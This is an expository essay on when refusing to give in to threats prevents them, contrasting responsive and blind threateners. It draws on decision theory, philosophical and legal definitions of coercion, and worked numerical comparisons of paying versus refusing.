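# Threats that were never responsive: when refusing to give in only brings the harm

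## When does refusing a threat prevent it?

A threat is a proposal of the form "do as I ask, or I will harm you". Blackmail, extortion, kidnapping for ransom and military ultimatums all take this form, and much of the practical advice about them is never to give in. The usual argument is that people who threaten mostly want something, so they have no reason to make a threat if they expect to get nothing. A person, company or government with a firm and well-known habit of refusing should therefore receive few threats.

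A policy of refusing threats deters only threateners who consider the likely reply before committing to a threat. A gang may send one demand to ten thousand addresses, a program may go on locking computers long after its author has lost interest in it, and a man may be too angry to care whether he gets any money. Refusal does nothing to discourage these threateners, and the person who refuses suffers whatever they threatened. The value of the policy therefore depends on how many threateners consider the reply first.

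### Two blackmailers

Suppose a blackmailer has discovered Bob's secret and demands a payment *C* of 10 (in thousands of dollars, say). Exposure would do Bob damage *D* of 100. Making the threat, which involves finding and approaching Bob, costs the blackmailer *a* = 1, and carrying it out costs a further *k* = 5. Except for *a*, these figures are ten times those of an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion works. In that example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to herself of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to.

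The cost *k* matters because it gives the target a reason to doubt the threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes most threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to find a way to be believed. We assume that both blackmailers below have found one, and that Bob knows they will carry out their threats if he refuses.

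Before Alice writes to Bob, she asks around, learns how he dealt with an earlier demand, and predicts how he would respond to hers. If she expects him to pay, she writes, collects 10 and ends up 9 ahead. If she expects him to refuse, she leaves him alone, because writing would put her 6 behind. Bob loses 10 if he is the sort who pays and nothing if he is the sort who refuses.

Mallory has a list of a thousand people with secrets, including Bob. He sends them all the same letter on the same day, whether or not they tend to refuse threats. He exposes those who refuse and keeps quiet about those who pay. Bob loses 10 if he pays Mallory and 100 if he refuses. His habit of refusing saves him 10 with Alice, but it makes him lose 90 more with Mallory than he would by paying.

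Alice is a *responsive threatener*, which means she threatens only if she predicts that the target is likely enough to give in. If Bob pays with probability *p*, she gains *pC* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *a* on average by sending a letter, so she expects to profit when *p* exceeds (*a* + *k*)/(*C* + *k*). With the numbers above, that threshold is 6/15, or 40 per cent. Mallory is a *blind threatener*, or unconditional committer. He commits to the threat whatever reply he would predict, but he stops if he gets what he demanded.

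### How a reply can matter before anybody gives it

Alice decides whether to write based on her prediction of Bob's reply. The reply itself comes after she has written, so it cannot cause her decision. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether Bob should treat her prediction as depending on his choice.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal consequences and treats whatever the act cannot affect as fixed. Once Alice's letter has arrived, Bob treats it as fixed, compares losing 10 with losing 100, and pays. If Alice knows that he reasons this way, she can count on the money. Bob would gladly have bound himself to refuse before she looked, because a binding promise made then would have causally affected what she found.

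Logical decision theories (LDT) are a family that includes functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). According to the *Guide to logical decision theory*, an LDT agent chooses as though it were choosing the logical output of its decision algorithm. When threatened, it considers what would follow if that output were refusal, both in its own choice and in the prediction of anyone who had worked out the output in advance.

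*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls the link between those two places *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two processes give the same output because they compute the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048. Neither one causes the other's display, yet nobody can coherently imagine the right answer changing on only one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, that match is only a coincidence, and swapping one for a green model leaves the other pink.

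Alice's picture of Bob serves as the second calculator, and it need not be as detailed as a brain scan. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by reputation, and real blackmailers can find out about a reputation. When threats are repeated, reputation also gives a CDT agent an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because each refusal affects what the next blackmailer hears. Mallory's case has no second calculator, because he has only an address and decides to write without computing or estimating what Bob would do.

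Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pure form of Alice's case, which they call "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the target $1,000,000 each, unless the target wires her $1,000 within a day. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the target's response perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. She therefore threatens agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT), because they would pay, but not those who follow functional decision theory (FDT), because they would refuse.

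The result still holds if the blackmailer makes occasional mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that a responsive threatener threatens a refuser by mistake. A target who always pays loses *C* every time, while a refuser loses *eD* on average, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below *C/D*. In the mechanical case the limit is 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares work through an error rate of 0.09 per cent, at which the refuser loses $900 on average and the payer loses $1,000. (They add that the agent should pay at 0.011 per cent, which looks like a misprint for 0.11.) Bob's payment is larger and exposure would harm him less, so Alice could be wrong almost one time in ten before paying became the better policy.

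According to a remark in the discussion *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*, if someone who never pays gets a blackmail letter anyway, the subjunctive dependence was never there. That is right for a perfect predictor. With a fallible one, the letter may also come from an Alice who wrongly predicted that Bob would pay, and the letter alone isn't enough to tell which happened. LDT remains in dispute, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, thinks its account of rational choice is mistaken. Both sides can still accept that Alice's letter depends on a prediction about Bob while Mallory's does not.

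### Two questions about any threatener

So far, threateners have differed only in how they decide to commit to a threat. They can also differ in how they decide whether to carry out the harm once the target has replied. Refusing in advance helps only if the commitment depends on the predicted reply, and giving in afterwards helps only if the harm depends on the actual reply. These two conditions are independent, so there are four kinds of threatener.

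| | The harm depends on the actual reply | The harm comes whatever the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment depends on the predicted reply** | *Responsive threatener.* A policy of refusal prevents the threat. Once a threat exists, paying stops the harm. | *Double-crosser.* A policy of refusal prevents the threat. Once a threat exists, paying buys nothing. |
| **The commitment ignores the predicted reply** | *Blind threatener.* A policy of refusal prevents nothing. Paying stops the harm. | *Unconditional harmer.* A policy of refusal prevents nothing. Paying buys nothing. |

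A school bully who has learned which children hand over their lunch money is a responsive threatener. He leaves alone the children who refuse, because fighting them would get him into trouble without getting him any money.

A mugger in a dark street is a blind threatener. He seizes whoever comes round the corner and lets them go if they hand over their wallet. He does not know who is coming, so he cannot know before he acts whether that person has resolved never to hand over a wallet.

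A double-crosser chooses his victims carefully and then breaks his word. For example, a kidnapper may target a family because he expects it to pay, then collect the ransom and kill the hostage, who has seen his face. A reputation for not paying would have kept him away, but once he has the hostage, paying loses the family its money without saving the hostage.

A former partner who demands money to keep photographs private, but intends to publish them out of spite even if paid, is an unconditional harmer. Malice isn't necessary, since ransomware also belongs in this category if its unlocking routine doesn't work, even if its author meant to restore the files. Bob loses 100 to such a threatener if he refuses and 110 if he pays.

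Few real cases fit entirely in one column. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson 2018) gives a measure for the cases in between. The force of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener does the harm after defiance minus the probability that he does it after compliance. If the two are equal, nobody has a reason to comply, however terrible the harm. For Bob, paying 10 to avoid a loss of 100 makes sense only if it lowers the chance of exposure by more than ten percentage points. Paying easily meets that condition if the blackmailer keeps his word four times in five, but not if he would expose Bob 95% of the time after a refusal and 90% of the time after a payment, since paying then lowers the chance by only five points.

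Myerson, writing about states, concludes from this that a threatener needs credible restraint as much as credible resolve. An adversary who expects compliance to bring only a further demand may prefer to fight at once. He thinks powerful countries tend to find it harder to make their restraint credible, because they have less to fear from the conflict they promise to avoid. *C* also has to include the cost of further demands. If paying Alice once brings her back next year, or brings her friends, giving in costs more than the sum in the letter.

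The two kinds in the bottom row, blind threateners and unconditional harmers, are both *unresponsive threateners*. (Whether "threat" is the right word for a harm that was coming anyway is a separate question.) Among all the people and processes that might threaten a given target, *u* is the share of blind threateners, *w* the share of unconditional harmers and *r* the share of responsive threateners. These shares include every Alice who considers threatening Bob and decides not to. Double-crossers need no symbol because refusing them is better than paying them, both before and after the threat.

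### Where blindness comes from

A threatener may be blind because it cannot predict the target's response. Mallory has a list of names and addresses, and he could not predict most of the replies even if he tried. The extreme case is something that cannot predict at all. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a reader gives the examples of a boulder rolling towards a car and a charging animal too dim to model the driver's thoughts. Everybody swerves, and rightly, because a reputation for holding one's course has no effect on a boulder. The boulder belongs in the table's blind cell because it was coming regardless and does no harm to a driver who gets out of the way.

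Other threateners could find out how the target will reply but do not care. Rage can cause this, and so can a conviction that the demand is a sacred duty. Ellsberg listed appearing irrational among the techniques for making a threat believable, and added that some threateners, such as Hitler, are believed because they are irrational. Indifference can also be calculated. When threats cost almost nothing to send and to carry out, the level (*a* + *k*)/(*C* + *k*) falls towards zero. If *a* were 0.01 and *k* were zero, Alice would profit from threatening anybody with more than one chance in a thousand of paying. She would then have little reason to ask around about Bob, and to him she would look much like Mallory.

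A threatener can also choose not to find out how its target will respond. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's example of a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency, so that it can't hear the debtors' pleas or threats. Another commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a threatener doing the same by sending a minion with an offer and no authority to discuss it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the side that predicts badly may even benefit from doing so, because the side that predicts well can see the other's commitments and has to work around them.

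Chosen blindness can depend on how people like Bob respond to threats, unlike Mallory's ignorance or the angry man's indifference. A threatener may decide not to look at the target's reply, or build a delegate that cannot, because targets tend to yield to threateners of that sort. In this *manufactured unresponsiveness*, the threatener ignores the reply, but chose to do so because of a prediction about it.

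### One target and the average

Mallory responds to his total takings, not to what Bob does. Suppose half of his thousand letters bring in money. He collects 5,000, spends 1,000 on the letters and 2,500 on exposing the five hundred people who refuse, and clears 1,500. If Bob refuses instead of paying, he loses 100 instead of 10 and deters nobody, because Mallory still clears 1,485 and writes again next year.

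If a hundred and one of the payers change with him, fewer than four hundred people still pay, Mallory runs at a loss, and sooner or later he stops. He only has to count the money for this, not understand anybody's character. A threatener of this type is *responsive to the average*. It cannot see one target's policy, but it reacts to how often targets in general pay. It therefore behaves like Alice towards the thousand as a group, but exactly like a blind threatener towards Bob. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that threats become more feasible as more of a population is likely to yield, and it describes measures against extortion as a public good, which people are tempted to leave to others. Here, each new refuser loses an extra 90 in the round that ruins Mallory, and the people who benefit are mostly those he would have written to afterwards.

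A threatener can also react to the average behavior of a group within the population. Mallory may know only that Bob is a dentist, and may have noticed that dentists pay. Mallory then reacts to the average among dentists. The smaller the group he can identify, the more one member's refusal changes that average.

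## Is it a threat if the harm was coming anyway?

Mallory would have written to Bob no matter what reply he expected. In that respect his letter is like bad weather, and arguably not a threat. The classification matters because advice such as "never give in to threats" applies only to threats, and economists, philosophers and lawyers have defined them differently.

Four situations show where they disagree. In each, Bob can give up 10 or lose 100. In the first, Alice is blackmailing Bob and wants 10 to keep his secret. In the second, Bob is 10 behind on his mortgage, and the bank writes that it will repossess and sell his house unless he catches up. In the third, a program copies itself onto every computer it can reach, displays a demand for 10, and erases the disk after three days if no money arrives. Its author wrote it to make money but has not looked at it for years. In the fourth, a boulder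 is rolling towards Bob's car, and swerving into the ditch will cost him 10 in repairs.

Bob's two outcomes are the same every time, so we can't use them to tell which of these is a threat. Adding the other side's gains and losses would not be enough either, because extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Most definitions therefore rely on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

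### What the speaker would want to do

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a statement that the speaker will respond to defiance by doing something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If he would have good reason to do it, Schelling preferred to call the statement a *warning*. For example, a householder is making a threat if he tells a trespasser he will shoot, but giving a warning if he says he will call the police.

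Alice is making a threat, because exposing Bob would cost her 5 and bring her nothing. The bank is giving a warning, because it would sell the house to get its money back. As Schelling noted in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a message that only reports the speaker's incentives benefits both sides if it works. Bob learns in time that he has to find 10, and the bank avoids a sale. The boulder comes with no message, although a passenger who shouts "look out" is giving a warning.

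The program is harder to classify. In a footnote, Schelling considered a threatener who commits himself first and tells the target afterwards. The commitment changes his incentives, and the message that follows is "in effect" a warning. When the program's author released it, he committed it to erasing disks, so the demand on Bob's screen is an accurate report of what will happen. The same is true of Mallory's letter if he has already made sure that he will expose everyone who refuses, and of Alice's if she bound herself before writing.

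Each of these messages is therefore a warning by the time Bob reads it. His reputation could have stopped Alice before she committed. Schelling stressed that obstinacy has to be shown by then, since it is useless once the message is on its way. Mallory and the program's author also committed at some point, but neither took Bob into account when they did. Schelling's distinction does not separate them from Alice, because it depends on what the threatener would want after a refusal, not on what they considered beforehand.

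### Worse off than what?

According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick has focused on the target. It compares his situation after a proposal with a *baseline*, such as what he had or could expect before it. This comparison separates threats from hard bargains. The owner of a first edition of *On Liberty* might demand an exorbitant price from Bob and "threaten" to keep the book if he doesn't pay. Even if Bob's life will be incomplete without the book, he is no worse off than before they spoke, so few people would say that the owner is coercing him.

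Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if the proposed consequence would leave the target worse off than the expected course of events would. The legal scholar Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, points out that Nozick wanted "expected" to "straddle predicted and morally required". The bank's letter about the mortgage is a warning on either reading, because the borrower can predict what will happen if he stops paying and the bank has a right to do it.

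The predicted and moral baselines can conflict over the program. If it has circulated for so long that everyone with a computer expects to meet it eventually, losing either 10 or the files is part of the predicted course, and Bob is no worse off than expected. By a moral baseline he is worse off, because nobody is entitled to erase his disk. Elhauge reports that in such a conflict Nozick suggested using the morally expected course if the target would prefer it, as Bob obviously would. The program would therefore still be a threat, however common it became.

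Both halves of this baseline have critics. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to the normal course of events, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were but is only making them a poorer offer. On the moral side, Elhauge complains that Nozick never defined what is morally required. Nozick also denied that employers coerce workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation, because the employers act within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objected that this treats coercion as an essentially moral concept.

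Still, people's rights and duties do affect which proposals seem objectionable. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White imagines an investigator telling the victim of a jewel theft that he won't investigate unless she pays $1,000. A private investigator may say this, but a police detective may not, because the detective has a duty to investigate. White also discusses the old puzzle that it can be wrong to threaten to reveal a secret that one is free to reveal. If Alice is free to reveal Bob's secret, her demand for money is a threat only under the predictive half of Nozick's baseline, because she would have kept quiet if she had not hoped for money.

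A moral baseline helps us decide who is to blame, and perhaps whether Bob should get his money back, but it doesn't help us tell whether a policy of refusing would have prevented the harm. The program's author has wronged Bob, but that won't stop the program from erasing his disk.

Nozick also set some conditions on the threatener. As *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists them, the threatener must make the threat in order to influence what the target does, and must believe that it will change the target's incentives. A boulder has no purposes or beliefs, so it cannot coerce anyone. Mallory meets both conditions. He believes that his letter gives each of a thousand people a reason to pay, and the conditions don't require him to have wondered which of them will.

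### The do-nothing default

A simpler definition replaces the expected course of events with a *default*, in which the other agent does nothing. Bob faces blackmail if the other agent's decision leaves him with two options that are both worse for him than the default, and the other agent prefers one of them. If the default is worse for Bob than both options, this is ordinary bargaining.

Extortion and trade offers can involve the same moves. One party leaves things alone or makes a demand, the other accepts or refuses, and after a refusal the first either does what it said or backs down. People haggling over a used car do this too, each repeatedly threatening to walk away. But walking away only returns them both to the default, whereas exposure would leave Bob far below it. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* says that extortion and trade offers differ little apart from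 this "default point".

People who disagree about the default will therefore disagree about who is extorting whom. If the default is that the bank does nothing and Bob stays in his house, both options in the bank's letter leave him worse off, and the bank looks like a blackmailer. If the default is what the contract prescribes for borrowers who fall behind, the bank is offering him a way out.

A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to a couple seems clearly to be blackmailing them. But if he caught them by accident while photographing the street, he might say he is charging a reasonable fee for suppressing a picture. If he regularly works where couples meet in secret, it is hard to say whether he is charging a fee or blackmailing them. People usually settle such cases by appealing to property, contract or custom, which brings back much of the moral baseline.

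Once a demand has arrived, Bob can pay or refuse, but he can't return to the default, in which nobody wrote to him. It isn't obvious why an outcome he can no longer have should affect what he does. With Alice, the default matters because a reputation for refusing would have kept him in it. That reason doesn't apply to Mallory or the program, because no reputation would have kept him in the default with them, even though both leave him worse off than the default and so count as blackmail under this definition.

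### If nobody could make threats

Under Elhauge's proposed test, a threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened in a world where nobody could make the threat. If the act would have happened anyway, the message is an *uncontrived warning*. The test does not depend on moral rights or on what the target expected. He designed it to explain when courts should refuse to enforce an agreement that one side obtained by threatening to do something otherwise lawful.

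Alice would have left Bob's secret alone if she couldn't have asked for money, and the program's author would not have written the program, so both threats are contrived. The bank would still sell the houses of borrowers who stopped paying, just as the boulder would still roll, so the bank's letter is an uncontrived warning.

Elhauge's main example is a dispute over Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In the Affordable Care Act, Congress threatened to withdraw existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the scheme, and it also withheld new money from them. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the threat to the existing money but allowed Congress to withhold the new money. Elhauge thinks the test explains the difference. Congress preferred the old Medicaid to none, so it would not have cut the existing money except to put pressure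 on the states, but it was willing to provide the new money only in return for the expansion. He adds that Congress made no move to abolish Medicaid after the Court removed the threat, which is unusually direct evidence of what it would have done without the threat.

The size of a demand can matter too. Elhauge describes a supplier who has agreed to sell metal castings at 50 cents each, but then the price of metal rises. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, though with several months' delay. The supplier may be giving a warning if he says he won't deliver for less than 55. If he holds out for 75, he is making a contrived threat, because a smaller increase would have been enough. By the same reasoning, the bank is warning Bob if it asks for the 10 he owes, but threatening him if it asks for 30 when it would have settled for 10.

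A contrived threat can be credible, meaning that the threatener would carry it out after a refusal. Making the threat can itself bring this about, for instance because he would lose face by backing down. Even a small chance that he would carry it out may be enough to make the victim give in. In another of Elhauge's examples, somebody holds a gun to your head to make you change a contract. Shooting you would gain him nothing, but if there is a one per cent chance that he is deranged enough to do it, you will probably sign.

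By contrast, a man who really is angry enough to ruin Bob even with no prospect of payment is giving him an uncontrived warning. But people can fake anger, or work themselves into it to be more convincing. Elhauge thinks this is why contract law looks for an objective reason behind a threatened act rather than simply accepting that the threatener was angry.

He would let people act on warnings because the harm happens if they can't. If the law stopped the bank from telling Bob about the sale, or did not honour a deal they made to avoid it, the sale would go ahead and leave both of them worse off than the deal. Or suppose a man with a grudge is going to hit Bob anyway, but will hit him less hard for a small sum. Bob is better off with the chance to pay. Preventing a contrived threat, by contrast, prevents both the demand and the harm.

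Elhauge and Schelling disagree about people who bind themselves. Suppose a supplier deliberately raises his own costs until his contract is no longer profitable. He now has a real incentive to break it, so by Schelling's definition his statement that he will break it is a warning. Elhauge would still call it a contrived threat, because the supplier raised his costs only to strengthen the threat. The same applies to anyone who makes himself blind on purpose.

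One version of the mortgage case is awkward for this test. Suppose selling Bob's house would cost more than it brought in, and the bank repossesses only to keep its other borrowers paying. In a world without threats, the bank would have no reputation for repossessing to protect and would leave Bob alone, so its letter looks contrived. (Elhauge devised the test for changes to a contract, whereas this bank is only enforcing the original one.) But it would be odd to class the bank with Alice, since Bob could hardly have got the loan if the bank had been unable to use the house as security.

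### If others expect you to refuse

We can distinguish Alice's threat from the bank's trade by considering Bob's reputation, even if their letters are identical and the bank would lose money by repossessing. On this approach, Bob faces a threat if he is worse off when others expect him to pay, and a trade if he is better off. Alice writes to him only if she expects him to pay, so that expectation costs him 10. A bank that expects him to pay gives him a mortgage, which gets him a house.

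The program reaches Bob's computer regardless of what anyone expects him to do, just as the boulder reaches his car. By this test, the demand on his screen is neither a threat nor a trade, and he should respond as he would to the boulder, by choosing whatever leaves him with the smallest loss.

By the same test, however, the program is a threat to computer owners as a group, because its author, like Mallory, was responsive to the average. He would not have written it if he had expected nearly all of them to refuse.

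| | Alice | The bank | The program | The boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would the speaker want to do the harm after a refusal?** | No, unless already bound: threat | Yes: warning | Commitment came first: the message is a warning | No speaker |
| **Is the harm worse than the predicted or morally required course of events?** | Yes: threat | No: warning | Yes, at least morally: threat | No threatener |
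| **Are both options worse than if the other party had done nothing?** | Yes: blackmail | Depends on what counts as doing nothing | Yes: blackmail | No other party |
| **Would the harm have come if nobody could make threats?** | No: contrived threat | Yes: warning | No: contrived threat | Yes |
| **Is Bob worse off if others expect him to pay?** | Yes: threat | No: trade | No difference | No difference |

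### Coming anyway, compared with what?

The tests give the same result for Alice, at least until she binds herself. They give different results for the program because each test changes a different part of the story. This is easier to see with Mallory, since he could have acted otherwise.

If Mallory had made no demand on Bob, he would have had no reason to spend 5 on exposing him, and Bob would have lost nothing. Compared with this default, the letter is blackmail. If nobody could make such demands, Mallory would never have compiled his list, so the letter is also a contrived threat. But if Mallory had simply expected Bob to refuse, he would still have sent the letter and exposed Bob when he refused. In that comparison the harm was coming anyway, and a reputation for refusing could not have prevented the letter.

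With the program, even "no demand made" is ambiguous, because it could mean that only the message was missing or that the whole attack never happened. If a fault had kept the message off Bob's screen, the program would still have erased his disk three days later, and he would have had no chance to save it. Compared with that outcome, the demand looks almost like a favour. But without the attack, Bob would have kept both his files and his money.

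Saying the harm was "coming anyway" can mean that it would have come even if no one could make demands, that it would have come whatever the threatener expected Bob to do, or that it will come whatever Bob does now. Only the second is true of Mallory, who would have started whatever he expected of Bob. The first is false because he had no reason to start unless he could make demands, and the third is false because he will keep quiet if Bob pays.

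### What the label decides

Suppose Bob has resolved never to give in to threats. If he uses the word as Elhauge does, the resolution covers Mallory and the program, and each time one of them turns up, refusing costs him 90 more than paying would. If he counts as threats only the demands he attracts by being expected to pay, the resolution covers Alice but not the other two, and he can pay to save his disk without breaking his resolution.

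The wider definition suits the purpose Elhauge designed it for. When a court voids agreements made under contrived threats, it deters everyone who might make such a threat. People who know they won't be able to keep the proceeds have no reason to threaten anyone, even if they never think about a particular victim. Bob's refusal, however, can deter only people who take the trouble to find out about him. He would be wrong to adopt the court's definition along with its policy of never rewarding a threat.

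The narrower definition makes Bob's rule safer, but he still has to work out which demands are threats. If a demand counts as a threat only when it is bad for Bob that others expect him to pay, then he naturally benefits from being known for refusing threats. But Alice and Mallory may send identical letters and differ only in what they did beforehand, which Bob did not see. If he can go only by the letter, he has to treat them alike, and whether he should refuse depends on how common each kind of threatener is.

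## How common must unresponsive threateners be before yielding is the better policy?

Suppose a hundred people or programs are in a position to threaten Bob over the next few years. All of them will approach him if he is known for paying, but nearly all the responsive ones will stay away if he is known for refusing. Which reputation leads to smaller losses for him depends on how many of the hundred are responsive.

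The comparison below uses invented figures and doesn't come from any of the authors named so far. It considers only two policies, always paying and always refusing, although Bob could also pay some of the time. It counts only his own losses, not those of other people who are threatened because his payments make threats worthwhile. It also treats the mix of threateners as fixed, although years of refusal might change it.

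### Paying and refusing compared

If Bob always pays, he loses *C* to each potential threatener. Blind and responsive threateners then leave him alone, but the unconditional harmers, a share *w* of the total, do damage *D* anyway. His average loss per potential threatener is

*C* + *wD*.

If he always refuses, he loses *D* to every blind threatener (a share *u*) and to every unconditional harmer. The responsive threateners (a share *r*) harm him only when they wrongly predict that he will pay, which happens with probability *e*. His average loss is

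(*u* + *w* + *re*)*D*.

Both expressions contain *wD*, so we can subtract it from each and divide by *D*. Refusing is better when

*u* + *re* < *C*/*D*.

In Bob's case the demand is 10 and the damage is 100, so *C*/*D* is 0.1. Suppose Alice and others like her wrongly threaten a refuser 2% of the time, and there are no unconditional harmers. If five of the hundred potential threateners are like Mallory, Bob loses 1,000 by paying. By refusing, he loses 500 to the Mallorys and 190 to the Alices' mistakes, so he should refuse. With ten Mallorys, he loses 1,180 by refusing, so he should pay. His losses are the same under both policies when blind threateners make up about 8% of the population.

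That limit is low because Bob loses much more by refusing Mallory than he gains by refusing Alice. Refusing leaves him 90 worse off with Mallory and, on average, 8 better off with Alice, which is the 10 he would have paid her minus 2 for her occasional mistakes. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if there are more than eleven Alices for every Mallory.

If everyone demands 50 instead of 10, refusing leaves the target 50 worse off with Mallory and 48 better off with Alice, and the limit rises to about 49%. It therefore takes the fewest unresponsive threateners to make yielding the better policy when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

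*C* and *D* should measure how bad the losses are for Bob, which may not be proportional to the money. If losing 100 would bankrupt him, it may be as bad as paying 10 twenty-five separate times. *C*/*D* is then 0.04, and he should start paying once blind threateners exceed about 2%.

### What happens to the unconditional harmers

Unconditional harmers do the same damage whether Bob pays or refuses, so *wD* cancels. Only threateners who would stop if he paid them count against refusing. A thousand more programs with broken unlocking routines would make his life much worse but give him no reason to start paying.

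Unconditional harmers can even give Bob a reason to stop paying, because he gets nothing for the money he gives them. In the population of ten Mallorys and ninety Alices, paying was better than refusing by 180. Suppose we add twenty unconditional harmers who each demand 10. They do 2,000 in damage whatever Bob's policy is, but if he pays, he also loses 200 to them, so refusing is now better by 20. Unconditional harmers who never ask for money don't affect the comparison.

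### Mistaken predictions

The more often responsive threateners misjudge a refuser, the fewer blind threateners it takes to make paying the better policy. The table shows how common blind threateners must be before paying is better than refusing, for several demands and error rates, with *D* at 100 and no unconditional harmers.

| Demand *C* | *e* = 0 | *e* = 2% | *e* = 5% | *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
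| 10 | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 25% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| 50 | 50% | 49% | 47% | 44% |

The error rate probably rises with the demand. When Alice asks for 50 instead of 10, the chance of payment she needs before she writes falls from 40% to about 11%, so she will write to more people who turn out to be refusers. Even if this raised her error rate from 2% to 10%, the limit would fall only from 49% to 44%.

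Alice can also make the opposite mistake of leaving a payer alone. If she overlooks one payer in five, paying costs Bob 8 per Alice instead of 10. Refusing then saves him only 6, and the limit drops from about 8% to about 6%.

### Bluffs

The comparison also assumes that Alice carries out her threat when she wrongly expects someone to pay and he refuses. If she is always bluffing, her mistakes don't harm Bob, and the limit rises from 8% to 10%. But bluffing also makes her less careful about whom she threatens, because she no longer spends 5 on exposing someone who refuses. If she demands 10 and each approach costs her 1, she profits on average from writing to anyone who is more than 10% likely to pay.

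These extra letters can do damage only if she sometimes follows through. Suppose her lower standards lead her to threaten 10% of refusers, and she exposes half of the people she threatens. Bob then loses an average of 5 per Alice by refusing, and the limit falls to about 5%.

The economist Reinhard Selten modeled a kidnapper who may carry out his threat even though he gains nothing by it. In Selten's model, as *Kidnapping Model* (2017) describes it, the kidnapper may kill the hostage if the family offers less than he demanded. The probability that he does so is a linear function of the share of the demand the family offers.

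Mallory's bluffing makes more difference, because his letters account for most of a refuser's losses. If he exposes only half of those who refuse, refusing leaves Bob 40 worse off than paying would, rather than 90, and the limit doubles to about 17%. If he exposes one in ten or fewer, Bob has no reason to pay him. It is therefore more useful to know how often blind threateners follow through than how often responsive ones do.

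### Further demands

A threatener may demand more after being paid. Suppose that each time Bob pays, the same threatener demands another 10 with probability one half. Bob then pays each threatener 20 on average, and the limit rises to about 18%. If the probability is four in five, he pays 50 on average and the limit is 49%. If it is nine in ten, he expects to pay 100, so giving in to Mallory is no better than being exposed.

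*C* should not include threats from other people who hear that Bob pays, unless they come from outside the original hundred. The comparison already assumes that everyone in the hundred who could threaten him does so once he is known to pay, so adding their threats to *C* would count them twice.

Always paying is a much worse policy if threateners can find out how much Bob would pay. If Alice knows that he will pay anything less than 100, she can ask for 99 instead of 10. Mallory sends everybody the same letter, so he may go on asking for 10. Refusing still costs Bob an extra 90 with Mallory, but now saves him 97 with Alice, so the limit is about 52%.

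### Not knowing how many are blind

Bob is unlikely to know *u*. If he only wants to minimise his average loss, he can use the probability-weighted average of the values he thinks possible. Using the most likely value instead can mislead him. Suppose he is 80% sure that only two of the hundred are blind, but thinks there is a 20% chance that forty are. Refusing is probably the better policy, but it costs 396 if two are blind and 4,120 if forty are, for an average of about 1,141. Paying costs 1,000 in either case, so he should pay unless he can learn more. Finding out which case he is in before choosing a policy would reduce his average loss to about 517.

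Counting the threats he receives is a poor way to estimate how common blind threateners are, because his reputation affects who writes to him. If five of the hundred are blind and he is known to refuse, he can expect about seven letters, five of them from Mallorys. His reputation has kept more than ninety Alices away, but judging only by the letters, he might wrongly conclude that most potential threateners are blind and that refusing is pointless. Someone known for paying would get letters from all hundred and could estimate the mix better, provided he could tell the Alices from the Mallorys.

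People may also object to the uncertainty itself. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that when probabilities are unclear, many reasonable people act as though the worst outcomes were likelier than their best estimate suggests, rather than as if they were averaging over any set of probabilities. If Bob's best estimate is that 5% of threateners are blind, but he fears it could be 20% and gives that figure a quarter of the weight, he will act as if the share were nearly 9% and pay. Paying appeals to someone with this attitude because its cost doesn't depend on *u*.

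### Ellsberg's critical risk

In December 1958, a grey-haired woman pushed a note through a bank teller's window in New York. The note said she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he gave her what she wanted. A glass of colourless liquid stood on his ledge. He handed over $3,420 in a paper bag, which she dropped on the pavement outside. When somebody picked it up and tried to give it back, she ran away.

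Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells this story from Ellsberg's 1959 lecture on blackmail and uses it to explain the lecture's model. The victim can comply or resist. If he resists, the threatener can punish him or let the matter drop. Casselman puts the teller's loss at 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and the woman throws the acid, and nothing if he resists and she doesn't. If he thinks she will throw it with probability *q*, his average loss from resisting is 100*q*. He should comply if *q* is more than one in five.

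Ellsberg called this probability the *critical risk*. In the notation used for Bob it is *C*/*D*, so Bob should pay if he thinks he is more than 10% likely to be exposed for refusing. The threatener needs the victim to perceive a risk higher than the critical risk. He can make the victim surer of punishment, for instance by binding himself to carry it out or by putting up something he will forfeit if he backs down, as Ellsberg suggested. He can also lower the critical risk by demanding less or threatening worse.

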